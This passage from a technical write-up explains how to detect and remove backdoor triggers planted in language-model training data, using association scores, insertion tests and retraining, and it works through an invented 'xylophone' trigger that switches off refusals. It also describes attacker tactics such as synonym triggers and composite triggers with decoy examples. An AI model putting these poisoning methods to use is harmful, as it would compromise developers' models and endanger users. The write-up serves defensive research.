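R is how often the model is expected to fail to give the attacker's response on new prompts that contain the trigger, and R̂ is the same error rate on the training examples. Nₑ is the number of training examples with the trigger, and d is the number of different models that training could produce. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. As Nₑ grows, the last term shrinks, so a trigger that the model has fitted in training must also work on new prompts.

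Wang and colleagues conclude that a successful backdoor needs repetition. The formula doesn't prove this, because it gives only an upper limit on the error, so a model could still learn a trigger from very few examples. Their experiment is better evidence, because on SST-2 two kinds of attack succeeded less than half the time with 25 or fewer poisoned examples.

BMC first trains a model on the untrusted data. It then lists every element that occurs in more than 0.5% of the examples. It counts single words with a hash table and finds repeated phrases and sentences with a suffix array, which sorts all the positions in the text alphabetically by what follows them, so that repeated passages end up next to each other. Other programs classify each example's sentence structure and writing style. Of the 15,104 distinct words in SST-2, 368 pass the threshold.

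Most candidates are ordinary words such as "is", so BMC tests each one on the model. It inserts the candidate into examples that don't contain it. If the model then gives the same label at least 85% of the time, BMC deletes every example that contains the candidate. It then trains a new model on the remaining examples.

In tests with BERT on three classification datasets and four kinds of trigger, BMC cut the average attack success rate from 93.41% to 11.20%. Even with all the poison removed, the rate would have been about 10%, because the models misclassify some of these inputs anyway. With CUBE, which clusters a model's internal vectors, the average was 21%. On clean-label poison in SST-2, BMC cut the success rate from 96.39% to 10.82%, while CUBE left it at 95.48%. The whole BMC process took under eight minutes, compared with two for ordinary fine-tuning.

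BMC found the planted trigger in every run. Its only false alarms were three offensive words in a hate-speech dataset. These words really do predict the label "offensive", so inserting them changes the model's answer just as a trigger would. Accuracy on that dataset fell from 95.64% to 90.22% after the examples were deleted, though Wang and colleagues say that deleting them did little harm.

The 0.5% threshold is a bigger problem for instruction data. "Xylophone" barely meets it, appearing in 52 of the 10,000 invented prompts, or 0.52%. In a set of 100,000 with the same 50 poisoned examples, it would fall far below the threshold. Wang and colleagues defend the threshold by noting that attacks at rates under 0.85% mostly fail, but that rate is 59 examples on SST-2, and an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than the rate. A threshold of 20 examples would suit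 large datasets better, though it would produce many more candidates to test. It could still miss triggers if an attacker divides the poisoned examples among synonyms, several of which activated the same backdoor in Raghuram and colleagues' tests.

BMC also assumes that a trigger works anywhere, so it inserts candidate words and phrases at random positions. This may miss triggers that a model learned at a fixed position. In Raghuram and colleagues' experiments, a model that had learned the trigger "tell me seriously" at the end of reviews classified only 35.20% of negative SST-2 reviews as positive when the phrase was at a random position. At that rate, BMC would classify the phrase as harmless. Inserting each candidate where it occurs in the training data would avoid this, and the prefix and suffix trees already record that position.

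There is little evidence yet on models that write free text. Wang and colleagues report one test on Alpaca 7B, where 1% of the training examples taught the model to write negatively about Joe Biden. BMC reduced the attack success rate from 44.5% to 0%, while GPT-4's rating of the answers fell only from 5.0 to 4.9 out of 10. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they adapted the 85% test, which looks for a single label, to answers that are all worded differently. For the "Sure" backdoor, the test is easy to adapt because the program only has to check how each reply begins.

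## Scoring phrases against responses and testing the candidates on a model

In the invented dataset, 60 pairs have the response "Sure" and 52 prompts contain "xylophone". Neither count is unusual, since 400 pairs have the response "Positive" and 120 prompts end in "it". The overlap is unusual, because 50 of the 52 prompts containing "xylophone" have the response "Sure". If the word and the response were unrelated, we would expect 0.6% of the 52 prompts to have that response, which is about a third of one prompt.

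An association score measures how much more often a phrase and a response occur together than chance would predict. A screener can calculate it for every phrase and every common response, without guessing the trigger or the target response. It can also catch poisoned examples in which the prompt and the response each look normal, such as Xu and colleagues' fluent instruction that always came with the answer "yes".

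### The z-score

He and colleagues score each word with a z-score. Suppose a phrase occurs in n prompts and a share p of the whole dataset has a certain response. If the two are unrelated, each of the n prompts has a chance p of having that response, as in n tosses of a biased coin. The number that do, k, would be np on average, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). The z-score is the number of standard deviations between the actual count and that average:

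z = (k − np) / √(np(1 − p))

Dividing the top and bottom by n gives the form that He and colleagues use, where p̂ = k/n is the response's share among prompts with the phrase:

z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

For "xylophone" and "Sure", p is 60/10,000 = 0.006, n is 52 and p̂ is 50/52 = 0.962. The numerator is then 0.956 and the denominator is 0.0107, so z is about 89.

The score is lower if the trigger is a common word. Suppose the trigger also occurs in 400 ordinary prompts, none of which has the response "Sure". Then n is 450, p̂ is 0.11 and z falls to about 29. The screener can raise the score again by scoring "ends with this word" instead of "contains this word". If no ordinary prompt ends with the word, n is 50, p̂ is 1 and z is about 91.

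The next table adds the case where the clean data grows a hundredfold but the attacker still contributes 50 poisoned examples. It assumes that ordinary prompts containing the common word get the response "Sure" as often as other ordinary prompts, and that 100 of them end with that word.

| What the program looks for | Size of dataset | Prompts that match | "Sure" among them | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
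| Contains "xylophone" | 10,000 | 52 | 50 | 89 |
| Contains the common word | 10,000 | 450 | 50 | 29 |
| Ends with the common word | 10,000 | 50 | 50 | 91 |
| Contains "xylophone" | 990,100 | 250 | 50 | 97 |
| Contains the common word | 990,100 | 40,050 | 90 | 7 |
| Ends with the common word | 990,100 | 150 | 50 | 125 |

"Xylophone" scores slightly higher in the large dataset, even though 80% of the prompts that contain it are now clean. More prompts contain the word, but a smaller share of responses are "Sure", so chance still predicts only about 0.3 matches. This is a big advantage over reading response groups, where the same growth mixed the 50 poisoned examples with 1,000 ordinary "Sure" answers. The common word is hard to detect unless the program also records where it occurs, because it has tens of thousands of ordinary uses and only 50 poisoned ones.

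### The log-likelihood ratio

Raghuram and colleagues start from the response and ask how much more common a word is in prompts with that response than in all the others:

LLR(w; y) = log [P(w | response is y) / P(w | response is not y)]

They estimate each probability as the word's share of all the words in those prompts, after removing very common words such as "and" and "are". They also mention a variation that counts each prompt containing the word once, however often the word appears in it. With that variation, "xylophone" occurs in 50 of the 60 "Sure" prompts (83%) and in 2 of the other 9,940 (0.02%). The ratio is about 4,100, and its natural logarithm is 8.3. For the common trigger word, the ratio is about 21 and the logarithm is 3.0.

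The log-likelihood ratio measures how lopsided a word's use is, while the z-score also accounts for the amount of evidence. A word that occurs only once in the dataset, in a "Sure" prompt, has an infinite ratio because the denominator is zero.

Raghuram and colleagues avoid this by replacing zero counts with a small constant, whose size can change how phrases rank. Judging by their published counts, they treated every count below about three as three. "Powerful" occurs 36 times in positive reviews and never in negative ones. If they had treated the zero as a one, "powerful" would have scored about 3.5, higher than the real trigger's 2.71.

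### Small counts and millions of tests

A high score is weaker evidence when a program has calculated millions of scores. A dataset with 100,000 distinct phrases and 500 common responses has 50 million phrase-response pairs. If the screener flagged every pair with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, it could raise 2.5 million false alarms in clean data.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Dividing 5% by 50 million gives one in a billion, or a z-score of about 6, which "xylophone" easily exceeds.

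Many harmless words also pass, because the link between z-scores and probabilities relies on the bell curve, which is a poor approximation when counts are small. A word that occurs only once, in a "Sure" prompt, has a z-score of about 13, which on the bell curve would be practically impossible by chance. But the true probability is 0.6%, the share of prompts with the response "Sure". The 60 prompts in that group may well contain dozens of words that occur nowhere else.

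An exact test avoids the approximation by adding up the probabilities of every result at least as extreme as the real one:

P = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of n. The word that occurs once has P = 0.006, far above the corrected threshold. "Xylophone" has a P of about 10⁻¹⁰⁸. Fisher's exact test is similar, but it also accounts for the dataset having only 60 "Sure" responses in total.

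These tests assume that the prompts are independent. If someone accidentally copied one harmless question and its answer 50 times, every phrase in the question would get a tiny P. The screener should remove duplicates first, but keep a record of them, since an attacker may also have copied examples.

### Words that score high for good reasons

A tiny P only rules out chance as the reason a phrase and a response occur together. Many phrases have a real but harmless connection to a response, and others score high because they occur alongside the trigger in the poisoned prompts.

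The dangerous requests in the invented dataset share some vocabulary. Suppose "steal" occurs in ten of the poisoned requests, ten of the refused ones and ten ordinary prompts. A third of these 30 prompts have the response "Sure", so "steal" has a z-score of about 23, close to the 29 of a common trigger word. The score correctly reflects an association between "steal" and "Sure" in this data. But deleting every prompt containing "steal" would leave 40 poisoned examples and remove ten useful refusals.

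The screener can find out which word explains the other's score by removing the prompts that contain one word and scoring the other again. Removing the "xylophone" prompts leaves no "steal" prompts with the response "Sure", so the association between "steal" and "Sure" disappears. "Xylophone" still scores about 87 without the "steal" prompts.

Task templates are a bigger problem. The question "Is this review positive or negative?" ends 800 prompts, of which 400 have the response "Positive". Only 4% of the dataset has that response, so the question scores about 66 against "Positive", and the same against "Negative". When the clean data grows a hundredfold, the question's score rises to about 660, far above that of "xylophone", because more data raises the score of any real association, including harmless ones.

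Calculating p separately for each task solves this. Half of all reviews have the response "Positive", and so do half of the reviews with the closing question, so the question's z-score is 0. If the screener treats all 100 unsafe requests as one task, p for "Sure" is 0.5 and the score for "xylophone" falls from 89 to about 7. That is still conclusive, since 50 matches out of 50 would happen by chance about once in 10¹⁵ tries. The comparison also removes "steal", which is equally common in the poisoned and refused requests.

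### What the z-score caught

He and colleagues tested the z-score on the four classification tasks described earlier, using BERT and poisoning 20% of the training data. They used three kinds of trigger: one to five rare strings such as "cf", a fixed sentence such as "I watched this movie", and a sentence structure. For the third, software rewrote each text to begin with a subordinate clause, so "it's a charming and often affecting journey" became "when he's charming, he's charming".

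They removed examples that contained a word with an extreme score and had the response associated with that word. A score counted as extreme if it was at least about 18 standard deviations from the average for all words. This differs from a z-score of 18 because z-scores vary much more in real data than they would for coin tosses. The table gives the range across the four datasets.

| Trigger | Poisoned examples missed | Clean examples removed |
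|---|---|---|
| Rare strings | 0.0% | 0.0–3.6% |
| Fixed sentence | 0.0% | 0.3–24.6% |
| Sentence structure | 0.5–25.9% | 1.1–26.5% |

The filter removed every poisoned example with inserted text. It also worked fairly well when the trigger was a sentence structure, probably because the rewriting made words like "when" and "if" far more common than normal. It removed up to a quarter of the clean data as well, probably because the ordinary words in "I watched this movie" also appear in many genuine film reviews.

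To catch sentence structures better, He and colleagues also scored each word's grammatical position, using a parser. Combining the two filters cut the share of missed poison from 25.9% to 7.2% on AG News articles, the worst case. It also raised the loss of clean data to as much as 37.6%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed after retraining, but each of these datasets covers a single simple task. In a general instruction set, the same loss could remove most of the examples for some skill.

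The combined filter and retraining removed the backdoors that used inserted text, bringing the attack success rate to within about 1.5 percentage points of the rate for models that had never seen any poison. Sentence-structure backdoors were harder to remove. On AG News, 7.2% of the 21,600 poisoned examples remained after filtering. These roughly 1,550 examples were more than enough to keep the backdoor working, and the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time. On QNLI, only about 100 poisoned examples remained, and the attack succeeded 19.1% of the time on BERT but 60.3% of the time on the base version of RoBERTa, a similar model. The number of poisoned examples a screener can safely miss therefore depends on the model.

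He and colleagues found that pairs of adjacent words worked worse than single words against the rare strings, leaving attack success at 100% on both datasets they tested with pairs. The attack put the strings at random positions, so their neighbours differed each time. Scoring single words and longer phrases together makes sense, since neither covers every trigger.

### How far 20% is from a realistic attack

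A 20% poison rate on QNLI's 100,000 examples means 20,000 poisoned examples, or 400 times the 50 or so that can be enough for a simple backdoor. He et al. tested lower rates only with sentence structures as triggers, and went no lower than 1%, which is still 1,000 examples on QNLI and about 670 on SST-2. At that rate, the word filter missed 0.4% of the poisoned examples on QNLI and 17.1% on SST-2, and removed about a fifth of the clean data in both.

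With 50 poisoned examples, the result would depend on how common the target response is. If a phrase always occurs with one response, the formula simplifies to

z = √(n(1 − p)/p)

A trigger phrase in 50 examples scores about 91 if its response is rare, like "Sure", but only 7 if half the dataset shares that response, as in a two-way classification task. In film reviews, ordinary words such as "bad" could easily score higher than 7, and a cut-off chosen for attacks on a fifth of the data would miss the trigger. The z-score is much better suited to finding triggers for unusual responses, as in the "Sure" experiment, than triggers for common labels.

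Raghuram and colleagues added the trigger "seriously" to 17 negative reviews and changed the responses to "positive". The backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, but the trigger ranked only 639th by log-likelihood ratio. With twice as many poisoned examples, it ranked 149th. They counted these ranks from the end of the list for words typical of negative reviews, which is odd because changing the responses to "positive" should have moved the trigger toward the other end.

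The word is too common for 17 poisoned examples to stand out in either direction. It occurs about 15 times in the ordinary reviews, 11 of them in negative reviews. Adding the poisoned examples gives 21 positive uses out of 32, and a z-score of about 1.5. Scoring whether a review ends with the word could also make the check work here. If the trigger came at the end of each poisoned review and no ordinary review ended with the word, the probability of all 17 being positive by chance would be about 1 in 60,000.

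### Inserting the candidates into other prompts

Lowering the threshold until it includes the 639th word produces hundreds of false alarms. Raghuram and colleagues remove them with an insertion test like the one in BMC. They insert each candidate into training examples whose response differs from the suspected target response, and count how often the fine-tuned model switches to the target.

They demonstrated this on their clean-label attack, in which 181 positive reviews contained "seriously". The table gives six of the ten highest-scoring words.

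| Word | Uses in positive reviews | Uses in negative reviews | Log-likelihood ratio | Negative reviews that became "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seriously | 185 | 11 | 2.71 | 90.9% |
| powerful | 36 | 0 | 2.34 | 54.2% |
| portrait | 35 | 2 | 2.31 | 1.3% |
| solid | 33 | 0 | 2.25 | 39.6% |
| beautifully | 37 | 4 | 2.11 | 36.3% |
| hilarious | 24 | 3 | 1.93 | 46.2% |

The trigger, "seriously", ranked first on both measures. The z-score would have separated it more clearly than the log-likelihood ratio did, since its z-score was about 12 and the other nine words in Raghuram and colleagues' list scored below 6. They also searched for triggers that would make the model answer "negative", and got no false alarms.

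The insertion test clearly ruled out "portrait", which is common in positive reviews but has no effect on the answer. It was less decisive about "powerful", which flipped more than half of the reviews. When Raghuram and colleagues used "honestly" as the trigger in another model, it flipped only 66.4%, so a fixed threshold between real triggers and strong adjectives would leave little room for error.

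All of this evidence comes from one model with 80 million parameters and one set of film reviews. The test can also understate a backdoor's effect when the candidate is only part of the trigger. When the trigger was "tell me seriously", inserting "seriously" alone at the end of negative test reviews made the model answer "positive" for 20.9% of them, compared with 99.2% for the whole phrase. A screener should therefore test the longest string that recurs in the data, as well as its separate words.

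### Telling a trigger from a persuasive word

Li, Yang and colleagues discuss the problem of persuasive words in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025). A word like "magnificent" pushes a review towards "positive", so the model can reasonably respond to it. *CSO-LLM* (2026) describes the same problem in a model with a "tell me seriously" backdoor. When a program ranked single tokens by how confidently they made the model answer "positive", words such as "effective" and "infectious" crowded out the trigger.

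The method in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* searches for triggers without the training data and uses two filters to exclude such words. The first drops every token that the model already linked strongly to the response before fine-tuning. When the response was "positive", this removed about 3,000 tokens but missed some foreign ones, such as the Romanian word for "healthy". The second filter lowers the rank of candidates whose internal representation resembles that of genuine positive reviews.

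Li, Yang and colleagues tested the method on ten versions of FLAN-T5-small, five of them poisoned. "Seriously" was among the top five single tokens in all five poisoned models, and the detection scores separated these models from the clean ones. The method needed 50 clean reviews for each response.

Someone who has the training data doesn't need the search, but comparing the fine-tuned model with the original is still useful. In Raghuram and colleagues' experiment, "seriously" flipped the original FLAN-T5's predictions on 11.5% of the negative training reviews, compared with 0.1% after clean fine-tuning and 90.9% after poisoned fine-tuning. A persuasive adjective should have about the same effect on all three models.

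For the "Sure" backdoor, the 50 refused requests in the invented dataset are ideal test prompts, because the fine-tuned model should refuse all of them unless the trigger is present. In pseudocode:

```
train a test model on the suspect data
controls = 20 ordinary phrases of similar length

for each candidate (phrase, response):
    prompts = 100 prompts like those containing the phrase,
              but with a different response
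    for each text in [phrase] + controls:
        insert text where the phrase occurs in the data
        rate[text] = share of replies that match the response
    before = rate for the phrase in the model before fine-tuning
    if rate[phrase] is far above both before and every control:
        report the phrase as a likely trigger
```

The control phrases show whether any added text would have had the same effect. The number of test prompts, controls and candidates depends on the budget. Testing 650 candidates on 100 prompts with 20 controls takes about 1.4 million replies, which is a lot for a large model. The program could reduce the total to close to 130,000 by testing the controls once for each position and response and reusing the results.

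### Large models and the ToxScreen benchmark

Hughes, Xing and colleagues published much broader evidence on insertion tests in July 2026. Their benchmark, *ToxScreen*, contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. When the prompt contains the trigger, some models stop refusing harmful requests, while others label dangerous messages as safe, respond negatively, or attack a particular person. The tester knows which behaviour to look for and has the model's weights, but doesn't have the training data.

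In one simple test, Hughes and colleagues added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the trigger that switched off refusals worked on 97% of prompts and ranked first.

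They also tried gradient-based search, which uses the model's gradients to adjust a short string step by step until it produces the behaviour. The standard version looks for five tokens that make the model begin its reply with "Sure, here is". None of the gradient methods recovered a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor. The search looks for any string that works, which need not be the attacker's.

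In the look-up, the trigger was already on the list and the program was given the position to insert it. The result therefore shows that a trigger usually stands out once someone tries it, but not that a random list would contain it. This limitation matters much less when screening a dataset, because association scores supply the candidates and the data shows where each one occurs.

A high success rate was not enough to identify a trigger. In the Llama-3.1-8B model, the typical random token also produced harmful answers to 53% of requests. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to classify messages, 97% of random tokens flipped the answer from "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger's first-place ranking did not help identify it. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th. These results are a good reason to include control phrases in the test.

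Hughes and colleagues separated many of the jailbreaks from the triggers by measuring how strongly changes to the input affect the parts of the model responsible for refusing. Planted triggers weakened this effect more than most jailbreaks did, and keeping only candidates that reduced it to 80% of normal or less removed most of the false hits. If the training data is available, an easier check is whether a candidate appears in dozens of prompts that share a suspicious response, which is expected of a planted trigger but not of a random jailbreak string.

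### What to do with a confirmed trigger

The safest fix is to delete the poisoned examples and retrain from a version of the model that was not trained on them. In the invented dataset, this means removing the 50 pairs that contain "xylophone" and have the response "Sure". The two ordinary prompts about xylophones can stay, since they teach the model that the word requires no special reply. The results of He and colleagues support this approach for inserted text, where deletion removed every poisoned example. Their AG News result shows why the screener should then check for poisoned examples that were missed, for instance by reading everything else from the same contributor and repeating the insertion test on the new model.

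Retraining can be expensive, so a developer may prefer to continue training the backdoored model on clean data. Results for this vary widely:

- Raghuram and colleagues trained their backdoored model on 20,000 clean restaurant reviews. Attack success on IMDB film reviews fell from 72.9% to 13.2%, but on SST-2, the source of the poison, it only fell from 99.2% to 86.4%. With 100,000 restaurant reviews it was still 52.9%.
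- Souly and colleagues brought attack success in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct close to zero, but this took about 100,000 clean examples.
- Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, used only 128 clean examples. In Llama-2-7B, a backdoor that made the model refuse requests containing "cf" worked 87.6% of the time both before and after. One backdoor did nearly disappear: a trigger based on GPT-4o's writing style, which produced rude answers, went from 83.5% to 1.8%.

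Training on ordinary clean data may remove backdoors so slowly because the data contains no examples of the trigger. Once the screener knows the trigger, they can target the backdoor more directly by adding counter-examples that pair the trigger with the proper response. For "xylophone", these would be requests that end in the word, with refusals for the dangerous ones and helpful answers for the ordinary ones. There seems to be no published test of this on instruction-tuned models with the attacker's own trigger.

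Souly and colleagues provide the closest evidence, and it is encouraging. They took GPT-3.5-turbo models that switched to German when a prompt contained the trigger, and trained them to answer German questions in English. Training on at least 100 such examples cut attack success to below 30%, even though none of them contained the trigger.

Kim and Lee added four triggers of their own to the poisoned training data, each a rare string paired with a different nonsense response. They hoped the model would learn to treat all triggers similarly. They then used 128 clean examples to train it to answer properly when their strings appeared. The attacker's success rate fell below 4% in every test on Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, even though the attacker had poisoned 20% of the data.

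However, Qwen3-8B followed instructions correctly only 77–81% of the time after Kim and Lee removed the backdoors for rude answers, compared with 90.4% after clean fine-tuning. The results also depended on how many triggers they added. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, adding four triggers reduced attack success to 0.5% or less, but adding six left it between 38.5% and 97.2%. Kim and Lee suspect that too many triggers taught the model to react to anything unusual in a prompt.

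Counter-examples probably work best when the poisoned examples are deleted first. If 50 examples pair "xylophone" with "Sure" and another 50 pair it with a refusal, the model is trained on conflicting responses and may learn either one. If the poisoned examples are gone, even a few dozen counter-examples ensure that the training data pairs dangerous requests ending in the word only with refusals. Counter-examples also offer some protection against poisoned examples that the screener missed.

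## Triggers spread over several words, prompt parts or conversation turns

"Xylophone" is easy to detect because it appears in all 50 poisoned prompts. An attacker can spread the trigger out in two ways. One is to use interchangeable triggers, each of which activates the same backdoor alone. For example, "make", "xylophone" and 囧 could each produce "Sure". The other is to use a composite trigger, whose parts must all be present, such as one word in the instruction and another in the text it applies to.

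Interchangeable triggers weaken the evidence for each trigger word because each appears in fewer poisoned prompts. With a composite trigger, the same words appear in every poisoned prompt, but the attacker can add harmless examples that contain only some of them, so that no single word reliably predicts the target response.

### Dividing fifty examples among several triggers

Tan and colleagues warn that using several triggers raises the entropy of the attacker's choice of trigger. If the poisoned examples are divided equally among k triggers, the entropy formula given earlier for topics gives log₂ k bits.

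The table divides the 50 poisoned examples in the invented dataset evenly among k triggers. It assumes that no ordinary prompt contains a trigger, so each trigger always occurs with "Sure". The z-scores come from the earlier formula for a phrase that always has the same response. The last column gives 0.006ⁿ, the exact probability that all n uses of a trigger have the response "Sure" by chance.

| Triggers | Uses of each | Trigger entropy | z-score of each | Exact probability |
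|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 bits | 91 | 10⁻¹¹¹ |
| 2 | 25 | 1 bit | 64 | 10⁻⁵⁶ |
| 5 | 10 | 2.3 bits | 41 | 10⁻²² |
| 10 | 5 | 3.3 bits | 29 | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 25 | 2 | 4.6 bits | 18 | 0.00004 |
| 50 | 1 | 5.6 bits | 13 | 0.006 |

All the z-scores are high, but the exact probabilities show that some words have too few uses to be significant. If the program tests 30,000 candidate words against "Sure", the Bonferroni correction sets the threshold at 0.05/30,000, or about 1.7 in a million. A word with three uses, all poisoned, has a probability of 0.2 in a million and passes, while a word with only two has a probability of 36 in a million and fails. A trigger that also has two ordinary uses, as "xylophone" does, needs four poisoned uses to pass.

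The scan for recurring endings fails much sooner because it skips any string that ends fewer than 20 prompts, and three triggers would have only 16 or 17 prompts each.

Words that are too rare to stand out individually can still be suspicious together. Even if all 30,000 candidates occurred exactly twice, only about one would have both uses in "Sure" prompts by chance, so 25 such words would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The program should count only words in the same position, such as the last word, because the poisoned requests may also contain rare ordinary words that occur nowhere else.

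### The responses still match

Splitting the trigger does not change the responses. The "Sure" group still has 60 members, 50 of them poisoned, and its diversity score hardly changes. A screener who starts from the responses would therefore find this attack as easily as the original one.

The group can also help reveal the triggers. If its ten ordinary prompts all end in different words, the entropy of the last words is 1.2 bits with one trigger, 4.0 bits with ten and 5.1 bits with 25. Sixty different last words would give 5.9 bits. A program can compare each response group with random samples of 60 prompts and report groups whose last words repeat unusually often, even if no single word repeats often enough for a test to flag it.

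### Whether a small budget can support several triggers

These calculations assume that the backdoor would still work after the split, which is uncertain. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted the names "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France" in about 5,000 classification examples, first separately and then together. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, "James Bond" succeeded 89.45% of the time when it was the only trigger and 88.21% when all three were present. Across three models, no trigger's success rate changed by more than 1.5 percentage points. A name that wasn't in the poisoned data caused the same error about 20% of the time.

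So several triggers can coexist in one model. However, each name had its own 150 poisoned examples, so the combined set had 450. The experiment doesn't show that three triggers could share 150 examples, let alone that ten could share 50.

If every trigger needs its own 50 examples, using more triggers makes the attack easier to find. Ten triggers would need 500 poisoned examples, and the "Sure" group in the invented dataset would grow from 60 to 510. Each trigger's z-score would fall to about 31 because "Sure" would be a more common response, but 50 matches out of 50 would still be overwhelming evidence.

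Triggers with similar meanings might each need fewer examples. Raghuram and colleagues tested this indirectly by training a model on one phrase, then replacing a word in that phrase at test time. The table gives the results on SST-2 film reviews.

| Trigger in the training data | Phrase in the test prompts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Give your honest opinion." | The same | 100% |
| | "Give your sincere opinion." | 99.78% |
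| | "Give your truthful opinion." | 99.67% |
| | "Give your candid opinion." | 95.61% |
| "tell me seriously" | The same | 99.23% |
| | "tell me earnestly" | 97.48% |
| | "tell me sincerely" | 90.68% |
| | "tell me solemnly" | 16.34% |

The table shows that "solemnly" mostly fails as a substitute, although the paper describes it as another effective one. A synonym's success also varies between collections of reviews. "Give your candid opinion." succeeded on only 66.70% of the Yelp restaurant reviews, compared with 99.98% for the original phrase, even though that model's training data included Yelp reviews.

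Raghuram and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that an attacker could divide a 5% poison rate among "seriously", "honestly" and "earnestly", giving each word about 60 of the 181 poisoned examples. When they used "seriously" alone, the backdoor worked 91% of the time at a 5% rate, 50% at 3% and only 10% at 1%. "Honestly" worked only 6% of the time at a 3% rate. At 1.67% each, the three words would probably fail unless the model learned them as one trigger. The synonym results make that plausible, although "solemnly" failed despite its similar meaning.

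To catch triggers spread over several words, Raghuram and colleagues propose lowering the threshold to one standard deviation above the average log-likelihood ratio. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about 16% of all words would pass. SST-2 has about 15,000 distinct words, so the insertion test would have to check roughly 2,400 candidates.

### Adding up the evidence from similar words

Sivapiromrat and colleagues provide more evidence that models connect similar triggers. They trained Llama 3.2 on "James Bond" together with names whose embeddings were close to it, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land". The full trigger became only slightly more effective, rising from 86.76% to 88.16%, but its parts improved much more. "James" alone rose from 42.73% to 70.90%, and "Bond" alone from 40.76% to 51.81%.

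Training on the similar names also made the backdoor more reliable when other text separated the parts of the trigger. With 20 unrelated tokens between "James" and "Bond", the trigger succeeded 86.43% of the time, compared with 43.72% after training on one name. After training on less similar names, "James" alone succeeded only 43.00% of the time. Those models were also trained on several poisoned names, so the extra poisoned data doesn't seem to explain the gain from similar names.

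Several triggers can therefore strengthen a backdoor, as Tan and colleagues warn, mainly when the prompt contains only a fragment or an altered version of the trigger. This makes the backdoor easier to activate, but also easier to find with the insertion test. A screener who inserts only "James" would see a much stronger reaction from the model trained on similar names.

A screener can also group candidate words by their embeddings and calculate one association score for each group. Suppose ten similar triggers each have five poisoned uses with the response "Sure" and 40 ordinary uses with other responses. Each word has a z-score of about 9, while the group has 50 poisoned uses among 450 and a z-score of about 29. Grouping wouldn't help with unrelated triggers such as "make", "xylophone" and 囧, which need the check on last words within a response group.

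### Tracing a bad answer back to the data

Sometimes a developer discovers a backdoor because the model has already misbehaved. An influence function is one way to look for the training examples responsible. It estimates how the model's loss on a particular answer would change if one training example, k, had slightly more weight:

I(answer, k) = −∇L(answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(k)

∇L is the gradient of the loss. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes with the model's weights. A large negative value means the example made the answer more likely. Calculating H⁻¹ exactly for a large language model takes far too much computation, so programs approximate it or leave it out.

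Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on data containing one, three or five triggers, with about 300 training examples for each. The triggers were phrases such as "sudo mode" at the end of dangerous requests. For each triggered answer, they checked whether the most influential training example, as ranked by the method, contained the same trigger. They tried three versions of the influence function and also ranked examples by how closely the model's internal representation of each matched that of the test case.

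| Triggers | Llama-2, influence functions | Llama-2, representations | Mistral, influence functions | Mistral, representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72–73% | 100% | 79–82% | 100% |
| 3 | 33–52% | 100% | 31–39% | 100% |
| 5 | 26–43% | 100% | 16–20% | 95.7% |

Some of the decline comes from how Li and colleagues count successes. They count a miss if the top example contains a different trigger, although any poisoned example would help someone screening the data. Random guessing also gets worse as triggers are added. The data had equal numbers of examples with each trigger and with none, so a random choice would be right half the time with one trigger and a sixth of the time with five. On Mistral, influence functions did little better than chance with five triggers.

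Comparing representations worked much better and took less computation. But the test may have been easy, because the triggers were fixed phrases at the end and several had their own opening in the response, such as "Okey!" or "Good!". The method is still a sensible way to expand a search, since a reviewer who has found one strange pair can use it to find the most similar training examples.

### Composite triggers

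In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put one trigger word in the instruction and another in the text that followed. One of their datasets was Emotion, which has 16,000 short training messages, each labelled with one of six emotions. When 3% of the examples contained the full trigger and the label "joy", the backdoor in LLaMA-7B worked 100% of the time. Incomplete or misplaced triggers activated it on at most 2.06% of test prompts, about the same as in a model without a backdoor.

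This took far more than 50 poisoned examples. Huang and colleagues used 480, or 3% of Emotion, and added five more sets of the same size in which the trigger was incomplete or in the wrong place and the label was correct. That made 2,880 altered examples, equal to 18% of the size of the original dataset. With a third as many altered examples, the full trigger worked only 28% of the time, and one of the trigger words alone worked 17% of the time.

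The attacker in this experiment publishes the finished model and controls all of its training. The results don't show that a contractor who supplies a small part of someone else's dataset could do the same. The larger models also needed a higher poisoning rate for stable results, about 10% for LLaMA-30B.

ONION, which looks for unexpected words, did badly against this attack. When Huang and colleagues used common words as triggers and applied ONION to test prompts, it removed none of the trigger words from the instructions and 12.1% of those from the text.

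### What incomplete triggers do to the scores

Suppose the 50 "Sure" examples in the invented dataset have a composite trigger of this kind, and the attacker replaces 250 ordinary pairs with five sets of examples whose triggers are incomplete or misplaced. Each trigger word then occurs in 250 prompts. Both words occur together in 200 prompts, but only the 50 "Sure" examples have each word in its proper place.

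The table gives the z-scores. The last column is for a target response that a third of the dataset shares, as could happen with a common label. The calculation there assumes that the incomplete examples have that response as often as other examples do.

| What the program looks for | Prompts that match | Prompts with the full trigger | z if the response is "Sure" | z if a third share the response |
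|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger word | 250 | 50 | 40 | 4.5 |
| Both words, anywhere | 200 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Both words, each in its proper place | 50 | 50 | 91 | 10 |

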